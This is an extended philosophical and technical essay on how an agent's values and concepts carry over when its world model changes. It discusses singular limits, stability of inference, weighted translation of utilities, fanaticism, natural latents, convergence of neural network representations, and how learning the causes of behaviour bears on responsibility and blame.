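In *Singular Limits*, the physicist Michael Berry (2002) thinks that regular cases are unusual, because theories at different levels tend to use very different concepts. He describes two torches shining on a wall. If light consists of rays, the brightness is $1 + 1 = 2$ everywhere. If light consists of waves, the brightness varies from 0 to 4 and is given by $2 + 2\cos 2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ depends on how the waves line up at each point. As the wavelength shrinks, the bright and dark bands become narrower, so the brightness at a given point keeps varying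 between 0 and 4 and never settles at 2. The average over a patch much wider than the bands does approach 2. For green beams about six degrees apart, the spacing between bands is only about 5 thousandths of a millimetre.

An agent that wants every point on the wall to have brightness 2 is satisfied in the ray model, but in the wave model almost no point has that brightness, however short the wavelength. An agent that wants each square centimetre to have an average brightness of 2 loses nothing by switching to the wave model. A singular limit therefore disrupts only values that depend on a quantity without a limit. Many human values are safe because they don't depend on such a quantity. As Berry notes, an engineer can design a bridge without knowing how its atoms are arranged, and people who cared about bridges could go on caring about them after learning about atoms.

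Some jumps result only from a badly chosen variable. Berry's opening example is a maggot in an apple. Finding half a maggot is worse than finding a whole one, and finding a third is worse still, because you may have eaten the rest. By this logic, finding no maggot should be worst, but it is best. "No maggot found" covers both a clean apple and a maggot swallowed whole. If we plot displeasure against the amount of maggot eaten, the jump disappears.

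Batterman argues that when a limit is singular, explaining some phenomena, such as rainbows, requires concepts from both theories. Several philosophers disagree. *Emergence and singular limits* (2012) uses an electrical oscillator model to argue that the lower-level theory can explain everything even when the limit is singular. If so, an agent may be able to find all its old states in the new model, but it would still have to decide how to value any new states.

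### Values that depend on an error

Another argument for continuity is that every model an agent has is probably slightly wrong, so if a tiny correction would reverse the agent's values, its present values may rest on the error. This argument doesn't require the models to resemble each other.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, made this argument about predictions in the early twentieth century. A thermometer accurate to 0.2 °C that reads 10 °C can't distinguish 9.99 from 10.01. Duhem concluded that a deduction from a temperature of exactly 10 °C is useless to a physicist unless roughly the same result follows from nearby temperatures. Fletcher (2020), in *The Principle of Stability*, generalizes this into a rule that we may infer that the world has some property of our model only if all sufficiently similar models have it too.

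This is a rule about what we may infer. Fletcher distinguishes it from the mistake of early researchers on dynamical systems, who rejected any model whose overall behaviour could change after a small adjustment, as if the world couldn't be like that. *Selection, Stability and Renormalization* notes that above two dimensions this standard would rule out too much, because some models have no stable model nearby. The paper proposes requiring stability only in features that people can observe repeatedly.

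Duhem's argument gives an agent good reason to distrust any value judgement that a small correction to its world model would reverse, and perhaps to avoid irreversible actions until it knows more. But it doesn't show that the right values never jump when the model changes slightly.

### One small fact that matters enormously

Suppose a patient has not responded to anyone for weeks, and then a scan suggests that she is conscious. This one fact leaves nearly all of her doctor's world model unchanged. But it should greatly change how the doctor treats her, and following a rule that allowed only a small change would be callous.

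The usual reply is that the fact changes what the doctor's options are worth but not her utility function. Suppose severe pain has utility −100 if the patient feels it, the side effects of pain relief have utility −1, and the doctor had put the probability of consciousness at 0.005. Pain relief was then worth $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. If the scan raises the probability to 0.9, pain relief is worth $90 - 1 = 89$, though the doctor cares about pain exactly as much as before. The rise from 0.005 to 0.9 is also a large change in her beliefs. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) uses a formal model of this type, in which utility is one variable in a causal model and what an action is worth depends on the agent's beliefs.

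However, a tiny difference between models can completely change beliefs. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) compares two models of a quantity between 0 and 1 whose average is unknown. The models are almost identical, except that in one of them, results in a very narrow gap around 0.5 are nearly impossible unless the average is close to 1. Before any observation, both models give an estimate of about 0.5 for the average. If an agent then observes a result inside the gap, the estimate rises to nearly 1 in the model with the gap and stays at 0.5 in the other. The gap can be as narrow as we like, as long as the measurement is even finer.

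*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) describes such instability as something we must accept in order to learn. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) finds that inference can be stable or brittle depending on how we measure the distance between models. Either way, the reply about the patient applies only to the doctor's utility function, and her view of what is best can still change abruptly.

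The reply fails when the old model can't represent the fact. Suppose the doctor had only sorted patients into responsive and unresponsive, and gave no weight to pain in unresponsive ones. Her new model divides unresponsive patients into conscious and unconscious. She can't get the right answer by conditionalizing, because her old utility function has no score for a patient who is conscious but unresponsive. A map like de Blanc's would send both kinds of patient to the old state "unresponsive" and give their pain a score of 0. Her values would hardly change, and she would leave the conscious patient's pain untreated.

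Most doctors surely always cared about felt pain and used responsiveness as a sign of it. If this doctor did too, her old utility function never fully stated her values, and translating it faithfully is the wrong aim. De Blanc suggests giving an agent one large model with utilities for only some of its states, and having the agent generalise to the others. The agent could then treat a change of ontology as ordinary learning within the large model, but the way it generalises could also have jumps.

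### A jump between two rooms

Suppose an agent's old model contains two rooms that differ only in how often a light shows red. It shows red 60% of the time in room A, where the agent wants to be, and 40% of the time in room B. In the new model, the rooms also have locations, and the light shows red 51% of the time in the north room and 49% in the south room.

The agent translates by nearest match. The north room's 51% is 9 points from room A's figure and 11 points from room B's, so the north room counts as room A and gets utility 1. The south room gets 0. After more observations, the north room's estimate falls to 49% and the south room's rises to 51%. The south room is now the nearest match for room A, so it gets utility 1 and the north room gets 0. A change from 50.01% to 49.99% would have had the same effect. Unlike the humming rooms, these rooms have locations, so the agent can't treat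 the swap as just a change of names and has to walk to the other room.

The agent can remove the jump by weighting both matches by their probability. If $p$ is the probability that the north room is room A, the north room gets utility $p$ and the south room gets $1-p$. Suppose that the estimates come from 100 observations in each room, that the old percentages were correct, and that both matches were equally likely at first. Then

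$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.5^{\,2(r_N - r_S)},$$

where $r_N$ and $r_S$ are the numbers of red lights seen in the north and south rooms.

| Red lights, north | Red lights, south | Utility of north room, nearest match | Utility of north room, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 47 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 51 | 49 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 50 | no answer | 0.50 |
| 49 | 51 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 47 | 53 | 0 | 0.01 |

The weighted values are continuous at 0.5, but they can still change very fast there. With 1,000 observations in each room and the same percentages of 51 and 49, the odds that the north room is room A are about 11 million to one. If the percentages swap, the odds reverse, so a change of two percentage points moves nearly all of the values.

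With that much data, the agent should also doubt that either room is room A. A light that shows red 60% of the time would hardly ever produce only 510 reds in 1,000 observations. The formula gives near certainty to the better of two bad matches. If the old model was wrong about the rooms, $p$ may not be the probability of any fact.

Weighting also makes the agent's goal less definite. The agent used to want one room and not the other, but when the estimates are equal it doesn't care which room it is in. If the two rooms are the only outcomes, weighting doesn't remove the jump, since utilities of 0.51 and 0.49 express the same preferences as 1 and 0. It removes the jump only when other outcomes fix the scale, such as a garden worth 1 and a street worth 0 in both models.

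The loss of definiteness builds up if the agent repeatedly translates its blended values. At 51 and 49 red lights out of 100, one translation shrinks the difference in utility between the rooms from 1 to 0.67. After five translations the difference is about 0.14, and the agent barely cares which room it gets. It could prevent this buildup by keeping its original utility function and matching each new model directly to the original model.

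### Sharp boundaries

In international law, an island is a naturally formed area of land that is above water at high tide. Suppose an agent wants to protect islands, and a better survey lowers its estimate of a rock's height from one centimetre above high tide to one centimetre below. This two-centimetre correction reduces the rock's utility from 1 to 0.

No translation can prevent this. If the estimate can move by arbitrarily small steps, a utility that is always either 0 or 1 must jump somewhere or never change. The agent could give partial value to rocks near the boundary, but then it would care about something other than islands in the legal sense. That may be fine for an agent that cares about nesting birds, but less so for one with a legal duty.

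Sometimes no measurement is precise enough to show which side of a boundary something is on. Fletcher recounts an example by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, in which a particle slides without friction on a surface shaped like a bull's head, with horns and ears that go on forever. An arbitrarily small change in the particle's starting position and speed can decide whether it stays within a bounded area or escapes to infinity. An agent that wants the particle to stay can work with probabilities, which may vary smoothly, but its utility function still jumps between starting points that the agent can never tell apart.

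### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and two models never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in the probability of any event, then an option's expected utility differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between them. If utility has no upper limit, the difference can be as large as we like. Suppose the $n$th model in a series gives probability $1/n$ to an outcome worth $n^2$, and otherwise agrees with the agent's present model. As $n$ increases, the models approach the present one, but the new outcome adds $n$ to the expected utility, which grows without limit.

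Kadane and Chuang (1978), in *Stable Decision Problems*, proved general results about which decision problems are stable. A problem is stable whatever the agent believes if its loss (utility with the sign reversed) is bounded and varies smoothly enough with the unknown quantity. Squared-error loss makes the problem unstable for any beliefs when the unknown quantity can be any real number.

So far only the worth of options has jumped, but weighted translation turns this into a jump in values. Suppose an agent values every person equally and adds up their welfare, and a new theory of mind leads it to count each bacterium as a person with a weight of one in a million. The Earth has about $10^{30}$ bacteria, so together they matter as much as $10^{24}$ people, and the roughly eight billion humans hardly count. Nearest-match translation would have ignored the bacteria.

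One solution is to put an upper limit on utility, but this has drawbacks. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that certainly saves one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The uncertain charity saves ten lives on average, and many people would find it a reasonable choice. If we keep lowering the chance and raising the number of lives, we reach what Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of a prize to any certain but finite benefit, if the prize is large enough.

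Beckstead and Thomas (*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*) find that similar trouble arises even without expected utility theory, and that the alternative is timidity, which means refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*) accepts the fanatical answer because he thinks rejecting it has worse consequences.

A commenter on *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* accepts unbounded utilities if extreme outcomes are sufficiently unlikely. That keeps each expected utility finite, but every model in the series above can already meet this condition, and the jump remains. To restore continuity, the agent would have to restrict the models it considers, for example by never giving an outcome worth $n^2$ a probability above $1/n^4$. No evidence could then convince the agent that very high stakes are likely.

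Some preferences jump even when no large numbers are involved. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* discusses a series of outcomes, each slightly worse than the last, that ends in one so terrible that no risk of it is worth taking for a slight improvement on the best outcome. This preference violates decision theory's continuity axiom, which is about gambles rather than changes of model. But if a refinement of the model raises the probability of the terrible outcome from zero to one in a trillion, an agent with this preference gives up an option it had been happy to take.

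### Jumps in choice

An agent's behavior can change suddenly even if its values don't, as when Fred switched between two boxes that were almost equally good bets.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves this pattern for agents that maximise reward over time. If no reward changes by more than $e$, the best total an agent can expect after any action changes by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, so these totals are Lipschitz in the rewards. The choice of action can still jump where two actions tie for best. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) observes that the choice doesn't vary smoothly with the model's transition probabilities either.

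An agent can smooth its choices by *entropy regularization*, which adds a bonus for acting at random. If two options differ in value by 0.02 and the bonus has weight 0.1, the agent picks the better one about 55% of the time. If their values gradually swap, the chance of picking that same option falls smoothly to about 45%. But the agent often picks the worse option, so here it gets 0.009 less value on average than if it always picked the better one.

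If an agent maximises, it usually loses little when its choice jumps, because the loss is at most twice the change in its scores. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that no such bound holds for an arbitrary decision rule. Suppose three actions have rewards 0, 0 and $c$, and a model wrongly gives the first one a tiny reward $\epsilon$. An arbitrary rule could choose the second action under the true rewards and the third under the model's rewards, or the reverse. An agent that maximises chooses the third action in both cases if $\epsilon$ is smaller than $c$.

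The two translations of the red-light rooms also differ on this test. With nearest-match translation, an agent that walks south gives up everything it valued a moment earlier, however small the correction that sent it there. With weighted translation, it also walks south once the estimates cross 50%, but the amount it gives up shrinks towards zero as the correction does, so only its choice changes abruptly.

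## Concepts that are guaranteed to carry over to a new model

De Blanc's agent looks for the best match between two whole models, so a small correction can change which match is best. The agent would be safer if it knew in advance which of its concepts any good later model must contain. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which it can know this.

They study *latent variables*, which are unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to some observations but may explain them with different latents. Alice can represent an agent with its old model, and Bob the same agent with its new one. Alice and Bob can agree on the observations and still have different concepts, just as two theories of gravity can predict the same orbits but disagree about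 what is accelerating.

### Natural latents

Suppose Alice splits the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, these are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium, and Alice's latent is the temperature. Once she knows the temperature, she can learn nothing more about one chunk from the details of the other. The parts are then independent given the latent, a property called *mediation*. She can also work out the temperature from either chunk, so the latent has *redundancy*, meaning that each part alone determines it. A latent with both properties is *natural*.

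Either property is easy to get without the other. A full description of the first chunk mediates trivially, but nobody could work it out from the second chunk. The number 7 is redundant because knowing it requires no observation, but it doesn't explain anything about how the chunks are related.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

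Alice can compute her natural latent as either $f_1(X_1)$ or $f_2(X_2)$, and the two answers always agree. Bob's latent mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so once its value is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. Two quantities that are independent and always equal must be constant, since otherwise knowing one would give information about the other. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's, which is why it carries over.

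For the other direction, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use. Bob could use $X_1$, which mediates because someone who knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. So $X_1$ must determine Alice's latent. Bob could also use $X_2$, so $X_2$ must determine it too, and her latent is therefore redundant. The proof needs the assumption that Alice's latent mediates, because otherwise she could pick a constant, which is a function of anything.

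A utility function $U$ that depends only on a natural latent therefore carries over to the new model. If $\Lambda_A = f(\Lambda_B)$, the new utility is $U(f(\Lambda_B))$, and the agent doesn't have to choose between maps. The order of learning can't matter either, as long as every model along the way agrees on the observations and has a mediating latent, because $X_1$ alone fixes the value of Alice's latent in all of them. The theorem doesn't supply $f$, though, so Alice and Bob still have to find out which of their concepts correspond.

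The temperature agent can't use the gas example unchanged, because both models must contain the observations. In classical physics, the detailed state of a chunk includes atomic speeds, which the quantum model lacks. The agent could instead use readings from two thermometers at opposite ends of the room. Both models contain these readings and, in an ordinary room, predict nearly the same values for them. Close to absolute zero, the predictions differ and the theorem no longer applies. Unfortunately, the two meanings of "temperature" also diverge there.

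### Small errors in the conditions

Two chunks of gas give very slightly different estimates of the temperature, so even this latent is only approximately natural. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of *entropy*, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $X$. Then

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda_B) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2).$$

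The first term on the right is the information the two parts still share given Bob's latent. The other two measure how far each part falls short of determining Alice's latent. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the approximate theorem in a few lines of algebra.

If all the errors on the right are small, Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's, and halving the errors halves the bound. This is a continuity result much like a Lipschitz bound, but for a concept rather than a utility function.

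In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (the side that came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell count this error twice and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately, as in the formula above, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

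This also gives a bound on values. With $H$ bits of uncertainty, the best guess is wrong at most $H/2$ of the time. Here $H$ is 0.12, so someone who knows only the bias misjudges the median in at most 6% of cases (the true rate is about 1.3%). If utility runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the median, the average error in utility is at most 0.06.

But an average doesn't protect an agent that maximises. Nearly all of the uncertainty here comes from coins that are close to fair, and an agent that can choose its coin might choose one of those. If the coin is perfectly fair, knowing the bias doesn't help at all in guessing the median.

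### When the models make different predictions

The bound above allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observations. This is a serious restriction because a better model usually makes at least slightly different predictions.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which a channel carries million-bit messages. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is pure noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion. For Alice, the message is an approximately natural latent between input and output. For Bob, an empty latent is approximately natural, because there is almost nothing to explain. Their latents differ by a million bits, although about 50 bits of evidence would turn Alice's beliefs into Bob's.

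Whether continuity fails here depends on how we measure the distance between models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's models is about 50 bits, which looks small next to two million bits of input and output. Measured by the total difference in their probabilities, though, the models are almost as far apart as two models can be, because Alice is nearly sure that the output will match the input and Bob is nearly sure that it won't. One commenter on the post objects that Alice and Bob believe they live in very different worlds, and that seems right.

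The gap also depends on which latents they use. If both adopt "the message if it got through, and otherwise nothing", the latent is very nearly natural in both models, and Alice and Bob disagree only about which value it will take. The post gives a general method for constructing a more robust latent, called *resampling*, which draws a fresh copy of each observed part given the others and uses the copies as the latent. It proves a bound on how far two such latents can differ when the models are close, but the bound weakens as the number of parts grows. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* considers agents that mix several models. If a latent stays natural when the weights on the models change, it is natural in each model separately.

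### When there is no natural latent

An exact natural latent requires the observations to fall into separate blocks. Each value of $X_1$ and each value of $X_2$ occurs in only one block, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent within each block. The latent is the label of the block.

Even a small amount of noise can destroy this structure. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* gives the example of a fair bit and a copy that is replaced by an unrelated random bit 1% of the time. The two still share 0.955 bits of information, but every combination of values is possible, so there is only one block and its label carries no information. The original bit is still approximately natural, with an error of about 0.045 bits.

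Some errors don't shrink with more data. In *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times. The bias mediates exactly between their runs, but someone who has seen Alice's rolls can still learn more about the bias from Bob's. Bob's rolls double the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate. This adds half a bit of information, however long the runs are. The same should hold for learning the temperature of a gas from two equal chunks of it. Half a bit is fairly small, since a million flips of a coin give about nine bits of information about its bias.

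An agent can reduce this error by using a coarser concept, such as temperature to the nearest degree, but that leaves some of the agreement between the parts unexplained. In the post's example, two quantities follow a joint bell curve with correlation $\rho$. A latent that explains all of their agreement has a redundancy error of at least $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\rho)$ bits. This minimum is 0.29 bits at a correlation of 0.5 and nearly 0.5 bits at 0.99, but it drops to zero if the quantities are identical. When they are almost identical, the best compromise between the two conditions has an error of about 0.21 bits in each.

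Wentworth and Lorell also study looser latents that the observations don't determine. For example, the temperature of a bathroom may explain both the fog on the mirror and the goose pimples on someone's skin, though neither reveals the exact temperature. They thought they had proved that whenever such a latent is approximately natural, there is also one that the observations nearly determine, with errors at most nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. In August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. A computer has checked it, but it allows errors up to 1,771 times as large. Contributors have since lowered that multiplier to 96. A total error of 0.001 bits could grow to 1.8 bits with a multiplier of 1,771, more than the entire uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, but stays below 0.1 bits with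 a multiplier of 96.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) allows several latents to explain what the observations share. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A good model has a latent for the centre of each cluster, one for the centre of each group and one for the shape that all the clusters share. If two models both organise their latents perfectly by Eisenstat's standard, any latent in one model, together with the more general ones above it, determines its counterpart in the other. Natural latents are a special case, and perfect condensation is just as demanding, since each observation alone has to determine every latent above it.

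### Whether neural networks learn the same concepts

Wentworth and Lorell think that minds usually end up with similar concepts. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the babies hadn't already narrowed down what the words could mean. They also cite the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, the internal representations of neural networks approach a shared statistical model of reality as the networks grow and improve, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. Huh and colleagues tested this by measuring whether different networks place the same items close together, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025).

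For one simple type of network, the deep linear network, Ziyin and Chuang prove that two networks of different sizes, trained on different data, end up with the same representations up to a rotation. Most solutions that minimise the training error don't have this property, so the training method must be selecting the ones that do. Ziyin and Chuang also find at least six ways the result can break down.

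For ordinary networks, the disagreement is mostly about what the similarity means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to and notes that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) interprets that paper to mean that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as the number of possible correlations grows.

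*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) objects that the usual similarity scores average over whole datasets and don't measure how the networks use their representations. It finds that hard problems make networks spread their attention thinly, which makes their representations more alike. It also finds that networks can share information relevant to a task without using it. Two networks may therefore look similar on a problem that neither understands.

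*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a further difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk. It could represent dogs and sometimes make mistakes, or represent "dog or fox at dusk" and make none. A correlation between two networks doesn't show which, because they might share either concept. An agent that values dogs but not foxes needs to know which concept it has.

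None of these similarity scores tests for mediation or redundancy, so they are at best indirect evidence that networks learn natural latents. Most of the work is also on networks that process images or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to models that predict the effects of actions, an area it describes as largely unexplored. These models are closer to what an agent would plan with.

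### Concepts that survive but lose their value

A natural latent has to be something the observations determine. A reader discussing *Natural Latents* notes that people often care about things that data from typical sensors doesn't determine.

For example, two doctors could make identical predictions about everything they will see at the unresponsive patient's bedside and still disagree about whether she feels pain. But "responsive" is close to a natural latent, since doctors who examine her at different times will usually give the same answer. The theorem therefore guarantees that "responsive", which was only a sign of what her doctor valued, will carry over to a new model, but it doesn't guarantee this for "conscious".

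An agent can also keep a concept but lose interest in it, as the future accountant did with firefighting. Even if all minds came to share the same concepts, their values might keep changing.

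## Whether learning the causes of behaviour should change attitudes to responsibility

Someone who studies how brains work keeps nearly all of her everyday concepts and most of her everyday predictions. She still expects a friend who likes soup to order soup. But many philosophers think that blaming people presupposes a kind of freedom that no brain could have. If they are right, she should stop caring that wrongdoers get what they deserve, even though learning how brains work has hardly changed her predictions.

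*Determinism* is the claim that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. Quantum physics may make this false, so much of the debate is about *mechanism*, the claim that human choices are physical processes with physical causes, perhaps including some chance events. Greene and Cohen (2004) argue in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* that chance doesn't make a choice any freer, for example if random subatomic events settle whether you order soup or salad.

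*Compatibilists* hold that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, and *incompatibilists* deny this. Incompatibilists who believe in free will and reject determinism are *libertarians* (unrelated to the political movement). Those who accept determinism and reject free will are *hard determinists*.

The dispute is mainly about what the philosopher Derk Pereboom calls *basic desert*, the idea that a person deserves blame just because he did wrong and understood that it was wrong, whether or not blaming him does any good. Retributivists justify punishment on this basis. Consequentialists justify it by its benefits, such as deterring other offenders or keeping a dangerous man away from his victims, without having to believe that anyone deserves to suffer. Pereboom compares detention with quarantine, in which a city may confine the carrier of a deadly disease although he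 did nothing to deserve it.

A person who stops believing in basic desert can still support imprisonment for other reasons. The change in belief matters most where desert was the only reason to punish.

### Why blame might have to go

Hard determinists can put their case in four steps:

1. Retribution is right only if wrongdoers deserve to suffer in the basic sense.
2. Nobody deserves this for an action that factors beyond his control were enough to produce.
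3. Factors beyond people's control (the distant past, the laws of physics and perhaps some chance events) are enough to produce everything people do.
4. So retribution is never right.

In *Determined* (2023), the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues for the third step. He traces an action back through the neurons that fired a second earlier, the day's hormones, the person's childhood and genes, and the culture of their ancestors, and finds no point where anything uncaused could enter.

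Greene and Cohen defend the second step with a thought experiment. A scientist picks every gene of a man called Mr Puppet and scripts every significant event in his life, so that he will grow up to commit a crime. The method works on 95% of the people the scientist designs, and Mr Puppet kills someone during a drug deal. He is as rational as other murderers, so the law would hold him fully responsible, but Greene and Cohen expect most of us to see him as a pawn. They then ask how he differs from any other murderer, since neither chose his genes or his upbringing. The scientist planned Mr Puppet's, but it is hard to see why that should make him less free than a man whose genes and upbringing came about by chance.

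Pereboom reaches the same conclusion in smaller steps. He describes four cases in which Professor Plum kills a man for personal gain after thinking it over in an ordinary way. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's brain from moment to moment. In the second, they program him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trains him strictly as a child, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible.

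Michael McKenna, another philosopher, replies by taking the steps in reverse. He argues that it isn't obvious that the ordinary Plum lacks responsibility, so if no step makes a difference, it isn't obvious that the Plum manipulated by neuroscientists lacks it either. The argument is path-dependent, because the same cases and steps lead to different conclusions depending on which end you start from. The four cases give us a good reason to judge all the Plums alike, but we need another reason to choose which judgement to extend.

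The Mr Puppet thought experiment has the same weakness. Notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020) point out that Greene and Cohen have no other way of showing that people are incompatibilists at heart. The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes the opposite judgement about a similar case, in which Ann is a good person and Beth has been brainwashed into being exactly like her. He thinks anyone who takes the likeness seriously will find the two women equally free. Greene and Cohen agree with him about Ann and Beth, but they say the more you learn about Mr Puppet's life, the less you want to punish him for punishment's own sake.

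### Why blame might stay

P. F. Strawson gave the best-known argument for little change in 1962, in *Freedom and Resentment*. He began with what he called *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment and gratitude, which respond to the good or ill will that people show one another. In Mason (2013), *Attitudes, Reactive*, the example is a passenger on a crowded bus whose toe someone steps on. The toe hurts just as much if the other person tripped, but the passenger has much less to resent. We can set out Strawson's argument like this:

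1. Blame responds to the ill will or indifference that a person's action shows.
2. We withdraw blame when the action showed no ill will, as in an accident, or when the person can't take part in ordinary adult relationships, as with a small child.
3. Determinism doesn't imply that every action is an accident or that every adult is like a small child.
4. So determinism gives us no reason to withdraw blame from everyone.

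The third step seems clearly true. Hard determinists dispute the second, because they think accidents and childhood excuse people for a deeper reason that applies to everybody. Greene and Cohen say people want to know whether a crime was really due to the defendant *himself*, rather than to his genes, his upbringing or his brain, and that irrationality is only a rough sign that it wasn't. They add that there is no "himself" apart from these things.

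A compatibilist might reply that Greene and Cohen use that last point too freely, because it also supports the compatibilist side. If a man is nothing over and above his brain and its history, then "his brain did it" doesn't blame anything other than him. The legal scholar Stephen Morse makes a related complaint about courts. He calls it the "fundamental psycholegal error" to think that a cause is in itself an excuse. He argues that every action has causes in the brain, and that a newly discovered syndrome should excuse a defendant only if it makes him much less rational. Greene and Cohen accept that this describes current law, but they object to the moral intuitions that people bring to it.

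Strawson also thought that people couldn't give up the reactive attitudes altogether. McKenna and Russell quote a later passage in which he calls our disposition to have them "naturally secured" against arguments that they are unjustified. Readers disagree about how much of his case depends on this. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Pamela Hieronymi describes one common interpretation, that he is making a point about human psychology, and another, that he is arguing that nobody can use the concepts of a practice to condemn the whole practice. She thinks neither fits the central passage of his essay. McGeer (2014) finds a consequentialist strand in Strawson alongside his appeal to human nature, which would put him closer to the reformers than people usually think.

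People's inability to stop judging what others deserve would be, by itself, a weak defence of relying on those judgments. Greene and Cohen compare it to the way people can't help seeing space as flat, although it is curved. This does no harm in a grocery store, but someone planning a spacecraft launch should use the less intuitive geometry. Greene and Cohen think someone who writes criminal law, or decides whether a defendant should die, should likewise set desert aside.

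This is close to Wei Dai's account of how people keep an everyday model for valuing and add physics where they need it. But unlike the navigator in the analogy, who misses the planet if he uses the wrong geometry, a judge can't use predictive success to choose which picture to use. A judge who believes in moral desert and one who doesn't can agree about everything the prisoner will do after his release.

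### Whether responsibility is like a witch or like water

A discovery can show that a concept applies to nothing, or it can correct the concept. When people learned that nobody had magical powers, they concluded that there were no witches. But when chemists found that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, people stopped classing it as an element and went on believing that water exists. The sides disagree about whether learning the causes of behaviour shows that nobody is responsible or only corrects our idea of responsibility.

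The philosopher Manuel Vargas argues for correcting the ordinary concept of responsibility, a position he calls *revisionism*. He agrees with the hard determinists that the concept has a libertarian part, and that we have no good reason to believe in the freedom this part requires. But he thinks the purpose of praise and blame is to help people notice moral reasons and act on them, and that this purpose doesn't depend on the libertarian part. So he thinks we should drop that part and go on holding each other responsible.

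| Position | What it rejects | What "responsibility" resembles | What happens to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard determinism | That accidents, immaturity and the like are the only grounds for withdrawing blame | "Witch", as far as basic desert goes | It goes, but deterrence and protection stay |
| Compatibilism | That nobody deserves blame for what outside factors were enough to produce | "Water", because the word always referred to something ordinary | It stays as it is |
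| Revisionism | The same claim, but only for the corrected concept | "Water", after a mistake about what it is | It stays in a corrected form |
| Libertarianism | That outside factors are enough to produce every choice | Neither, because the old model was right | It stays as it is |

Hard determinists need not reject every kind of responsibility. Greene and Cohen want courts to go on distinguishing sane, unthreatened adults from children and people acting under threat, because the law can deter only the first group. They are even willing to call those adults' actions free, but they give up retribution. *On the Potential of Neuroscience*, a comment on their paper, accepts their conclusions about the law but calls their determinism unnecessary and even dangerous, because it would leave less room for continuing moral judgement.

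Pereboom can object that Vargas keeps the word "responsibility" but drops the idea it stood for. If blame is right because it makes people better at responding to moral reasons, then wrongdoers don't deserve it in the basic sense. That seems correct. Vargas can reply that chemists also lost something when they stopped thinking of water as an element, and that they were right not to miss it. Whether people would miss basic desert depends on why they wanted wrongdoers to suffer, not on the name we give to what is left.

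The disagreement looks different once we write down the value at stake. Suppose a person's utility function counts a wrongdoer's suffering as good by an amount $r$ if he acted freely, and always counts it as bad by a smaller amount $c$. Then

$$U = rF - c,$$

where $F$ is 1 for a free action and 0 otherwise.

A hard determinist thinks that learning about brains shows that $F$ is always 0. The utility function stays the same, and the person changes her mind about punishment much as Fred changed his mind about which box to ask for. A compatibilist thinks that $F$ always meant something like "acted rationally and not under threat", so it is often 1 and nothing needs to change. The two sides disagree about what $F$ meant in the person's original utility function, but neither thinks that her fundamental values should change.

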